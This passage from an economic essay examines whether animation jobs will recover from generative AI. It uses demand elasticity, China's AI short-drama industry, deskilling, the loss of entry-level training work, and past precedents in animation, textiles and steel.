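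If the halved cost alone explained the almost sevenfold output, the elasticity would be about 2.7, well above the level required in either case in the table. But this was a new product growing from a small base on one platform, and a new format can grow quickly even when its price doesn't change. Some of the AI serials also probably replaced serials that people would otherwise have made by older methods.

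Total spending has grown quickly too. The data company DataEye expects the Chinese market for AI dramas to reach 40 billion yuan in 2026, up 138 per cent from 2025, according to DoNews' *WAIC论坛首发数据*. The market would then be 2.4 times its 2025 size, not far short of the 2.8 times that a 90 per cent labour saving requires. However, AI dramas that imitate live action drew 67 per cent of views in the first half of the year, while 3D animation drew 16 per cent and 2D animation 8 per cent. Much of the money may therefore have shifted from live-action dramas, whose actors and crews were losing work.

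According to Fast Company中文版's *AI 漫剧，造得出爆款，造得出好生意吗？* (2026), about nine in ten companies making AI comic dramas lose money despite this demand, and 70 to 80 per cent of their costs go on advertising. With so much spent on advertising, cheaper labour does less to lower prices. If labour is only 20 per cent of the total cost, a 90 per cent labour saving lowers that total by just 18 per cent. Demand would then need a price elasticity of about 11.6 to keep employment level, far higher than in any of the industries Bessen studied.

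Viewers' time sets another limit. A streaming service can release ten times as many cartoons to the same audience, but each will have a tenth of the viewers on average. A cartoon that costs $28 a minute to make will usually lose money if it earns a tenth of what a $100-a-minute cartoon used to earn. If viewers spend no more in total, that money can pay for only about 3.6 times as much animation, which again leaves 36 jobs in every 100.

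Chinese audiences have not yet reached such a limit. Total plays of AI dramas on the video app Douyin peaked for the half-year in June. DoNews' columnist argues that attention failed to keep pace with the 221,900 new titles released in those six months, only 1,055 of which passed 100 million plays. But average plays per title rose from 789,000 in January to 4.1 million in June. The June average is that month's total plays divided by its new titles, so it probably includes plays of older titles. Plays of very short episodes are also a poor measure of hours watched.

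Animation could take some of the time people now spend on games, social media and live action. An investor quoted by Gerut lists TikTok, YouTube and video games among Netflix's competitors. Those competitors can also use AI to produce more, so cheaper animation won't necessarily get a larger share of people's time.

### Does the extra work need people?

Producing more animation has always required some workers, but often different people or people elsewhere. The extra drawing for television went largely to Asia, and in the 1990s many of the new jobs in Los Angeles went to graduates rather than former cel painters.

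In China, AI drama companies were advertising more than 19,000 jobs on a single day, according to *上半年国内AI剧漫剧用户规模破6亿 爆款内容向中小微工作室转移* (罗, 2026), a Shanghai Securities News report on DataEye's research. AI directors most commonly earned 10,000 to 15,000 yuan a month, while most people who generated shots earned 5,000 to 8,000. Some hit AI dramas came from small studios in inland towns, so AI may be moving work away from established centres as well as reducing it.

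The losses were large too. Zhoutu Culture, a live-action producer in Zhengzhou, went from more than 500 employees at its 2025 peak to about 200, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. AI was one cause, and a major platform's withdrawal of guaranteed funding was another. Zhoutu offered many of its directors AI work at about 30 per cent less pay. According to one director, Li Jun, eight of the ten or so she knew accepted. She refused, although she found she could learn the job in a day or two. Her account looks like deskilling, at least for the simpler productions.

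Yicai Global's *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* puts direct employment across the short-drama industry at about 219,000 in 2024. Without a comparable count for 2026, nobody can tell whether the new jobs outnumber the lost ones.

China's micro-drama output may have grown fast enough for employment to recover, as it did after earlier technology changes. An AI-generated digest of Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that an animated-drama team shrank from six people to one in three months. If every team shrank that much, the industry would need six times the output to employ as many people. In the first quarter of 2026, it released nearly four times as many short dramas as in the whole of 2025, about 16 times the earlier rate. But titles vary greatly in length and effort, and companies that lose money cannot keep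 releasing them at that rate indefinitely.

### Is generative AI the same kind of tool?

The optimistic view that jobs will recover again assumes that generative AI resembles earlier tools in the ways that affected jobs. Critics point to several differences, but most of them have at least a partial precedent in animation.

**Generative AI reaches many stages of production at once.** Qidian Interactive, an AI-video studio in Wuxi, has built a program that suggests a premise, drafts dialogue, creates storyboards, places characters in a scene and assesses the ending. In *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One*, its founder told Sixth Tone that a fantasy project planned to take three years and cost 8 to 10 million yuan took two months and cost about 1 million.

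Like AI, runaway production and CG removed several stages of work at once, but storyboarding stayed in Los Angeles and CG created new specialisms. Inkers could move to painting because the Xerox camera replaced only inking. AI leaves fewer neighbouring jobs unaffected. The best counterargument is that faster generation produces more material to check. A project director at Qidian who once reviewed perhaps 20 shots a week now reviews dozens or even hundreds a day. Still, the studio needs only one or two people for each of its three main steps, plus a team leader.

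**Generative AI is trained on the workers' own output.** Studios have long reused artists' old work to avoid paying for new work, as MGM did with its reissues and Filmation with its stock of drawings. Those studios could only repeat what someone had already drawn, but a model trained on an artist's drawings can produce a pose the artist never drew.

At Qidian, former animators and lighting artists help turn their craft into prompts and presets, and the company plans to license the program to other studios. Chen Hao, the technical director who built it, told Sixth Tone that "one day it might replace me as well". Artists can fare better when they control the model. Davies and colleagues describe Yoshimi Kurata, a 70-year-old comics artist who is working with a Korean company on a model trained on his own drawings so that he can keep producing. Few studio animators own the drawings they would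 need to do the same.

**Generative AI spreads faster.** Individual studios have changed quickly before. The Xerox camera replaced almost all of Disney's inkers within about two years. Change across the whole industry usually took longer. Disney closed its Florida studio in 2004, nine years after it released *Toy Story*. In China, the video model Seedance 2.0 appeared in February 2026, and AI made more than 95 per cent of the short dramas released that quarter. Sixth Tone reports that the share fell to 64 per cent in the next quarter, partly because producers revived shelved live-action projects.

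Bessen argues that the speed of automation affects the pace of job changes, while the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink. This is a fair reply to people who infer permanent losses from speed alone. But a fast change gives workers less time to retrain, and an industry could still be recovering from one generation of tools when the next arrives. The labour saving may also keep growing. If it rose from 90 to 95 per cent, spending on animation would have to be 4.8 times its original level to preserve employment, rather than 2.8 times.

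**Clients and amateurs can use generative AI directly.** Woodbridge and O'Hare write in *Dream Machine* (2026) that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can approach the surface quality of a full studio's work in 2020. Cheap software had already let small teams make good films, as Blender did for *Flow*, but people still had to learn to model and animate. If an advertiser can now generate its own cartoon, demand for animation rises without increasing employment at studios.

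The optimist can reply that many clients will still pay someone with taste and experience, just as people with good phone cameras still hire wedding photographers. Some amateurs will also become professionals. They will often be self-employed, so they could add to the amount of paid animation work without appearing in union or payroll counts.

**The skills people would move to are also exposed.** Some of Disney's cel painters learned to paint on a computer, but that job disappeared a little over a decade later. In China, the cycle has been much shorter. Studios began employing people to generate a shot repeatedly until one was usable, which workers call "drawing cards". *AI漫剧市场大爆发 AI剪辑师招聘需求暴涨近180%* (央视财经, 2026) reports that by August 2026 newer tools could keep characters consistent across a story and needed less of this trial and error, while advertisements for AI editors had risen by nearly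 180 per cent.

Other new jobs keep appearing. 钛媒体's *招聘大拆解* reports that one company began hiring people in May to test AI models and solve its drama teams' production problems. One can therefore reply to the critic that new tasks can replace old ones even when each lasts only a short time. This may keep total employment up, but workers who have to find a new specialism every year or two bear most of the burden.

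### Who would train the next senior artists?

The in-betweening and clean-up that once trained beginners are among the easiest tasks to automate. Davies and colleagues report that AI tools cut the time for in-between frames from a week to four or five hours at K&K Design, a studio in Nagoya. Marie-Josée Saint-Pierre, an animator and professor at Université Laval, told a conference in September 2026 that juniors learn by doing such work, and asked who the senior artists would be in a decade if it disappeared (Lang, 2026, *Canada Debates AI's Place In Animation At OIAF's TAC*).

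In a trade of 1,200 artists with 30-year careers, 40 would retire and 40 would begin each year. If studios hired only ten beginners a year for a decade, the trade would end up 300 artists short, and all the missing artists would be people with up to ten years' experience. Each studio still has a reason to cut junior jobs, because it saves the wages now, while any shortage comes later and falls partly on its competitors.

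A simulation suggests that most of the job loss could come from reduced hiring. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, about 22 fewer people have jobs by the end, 13 because of reduced hiring and nearly nine because of layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, firms expand enough that unemployment hardly changes. The model does not represent animation, and its thresholds are not comparable with those in the formula, but it shows how people who already have jobs can fare better than people trying to get hired.

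The Los Angeles animation industry has lost entry-level work before, when television studios sent most in-betweening abroad. In the 1990s, employers made up for a shortage of experienced animators by hiring art-school graduates and artists from other countries. The trade survived the loss of its old training system, although students had to pay for more of their own training.

Offshoring is only a partly reassuring precedent. When in-betweening moved to Asia, beginners there could still learn by doing it, and American studios could later hire experienced animators from abroad. If software does the drawing everywhere, no other country will be training artists whom those studios could hire later.

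New entry-level jobs could take over this role. Qidian hired more than 50 people within a month of opening its Wuxi production base, nearly half of them recent graduates. One who graduated this year already leads a small team. He told Sixth Tone that his art training had developed his visual judgement. It is still uncertain whether people can gain that judgement mainly by choosing between generated shots. Saint-Pierre thinks students still need to draw and animate to evaluate what AI produces.

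There is also a limit to how bad this problem can get. If AI can eventually do the senior artists' work too, studios won't be short of senior artists, but jobs won't recover. If it can't, experienced artists will become scarce and their pay should rise, which would give studios and students a reason to invest in training again. The shortage would still take years to correct, because newly trained animators would need that time to gain experience.

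### How much two recoveries can prove

Animation has recovered from both of its deep falls, but two recoveries are weak evidence that it will recover again. If each had only an even chance, both would still happen one time in four. The fall in the 1980s came mainly from subcontracting, so the boom that followed was not a recovery from a labour-saving tool. In the fall after 2001, Disney's overpriced workforce and weak films also caused many of the cuts. Hand inking at Disney, which a machine clearly did replace, never recovered.

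Most of the detailed evidence also comes from Disney. Its managers chose to expand in the 1980s and to give up hand-drawn animation in 2003, and different managers might have decided otherwise with the same tools. Union totals in Los Angeles include other employers, but these don't provide independent evidence because they competed with Disney for the same artists and often copied its strategy.

Davies and colleagues look beyond animation and find no sign that digital effects reduced employment in film. Their evidence is indirect, because no long-run count of effects jobs exists. They use credits on each year's 15 most expensive live-action films, which are the films most likely to have large effects crews. They also use total employment in cinema and sound recording, which could rise even if model makers lost their jobs.

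Choosing animation as the example also favours optimism, since people compare AI with animation's earlier tools partly because the industry survived them. Cinema musicians saw no similar recovery after sound arrived. In two industries that Bessen studied, decades of growth ended in lasting decline. By 1900, the cotton industry already had a longer record of recovery than animation has today, yet American broadwoven textile mills went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to only 16,000 in 2011. Primary steel went from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period.
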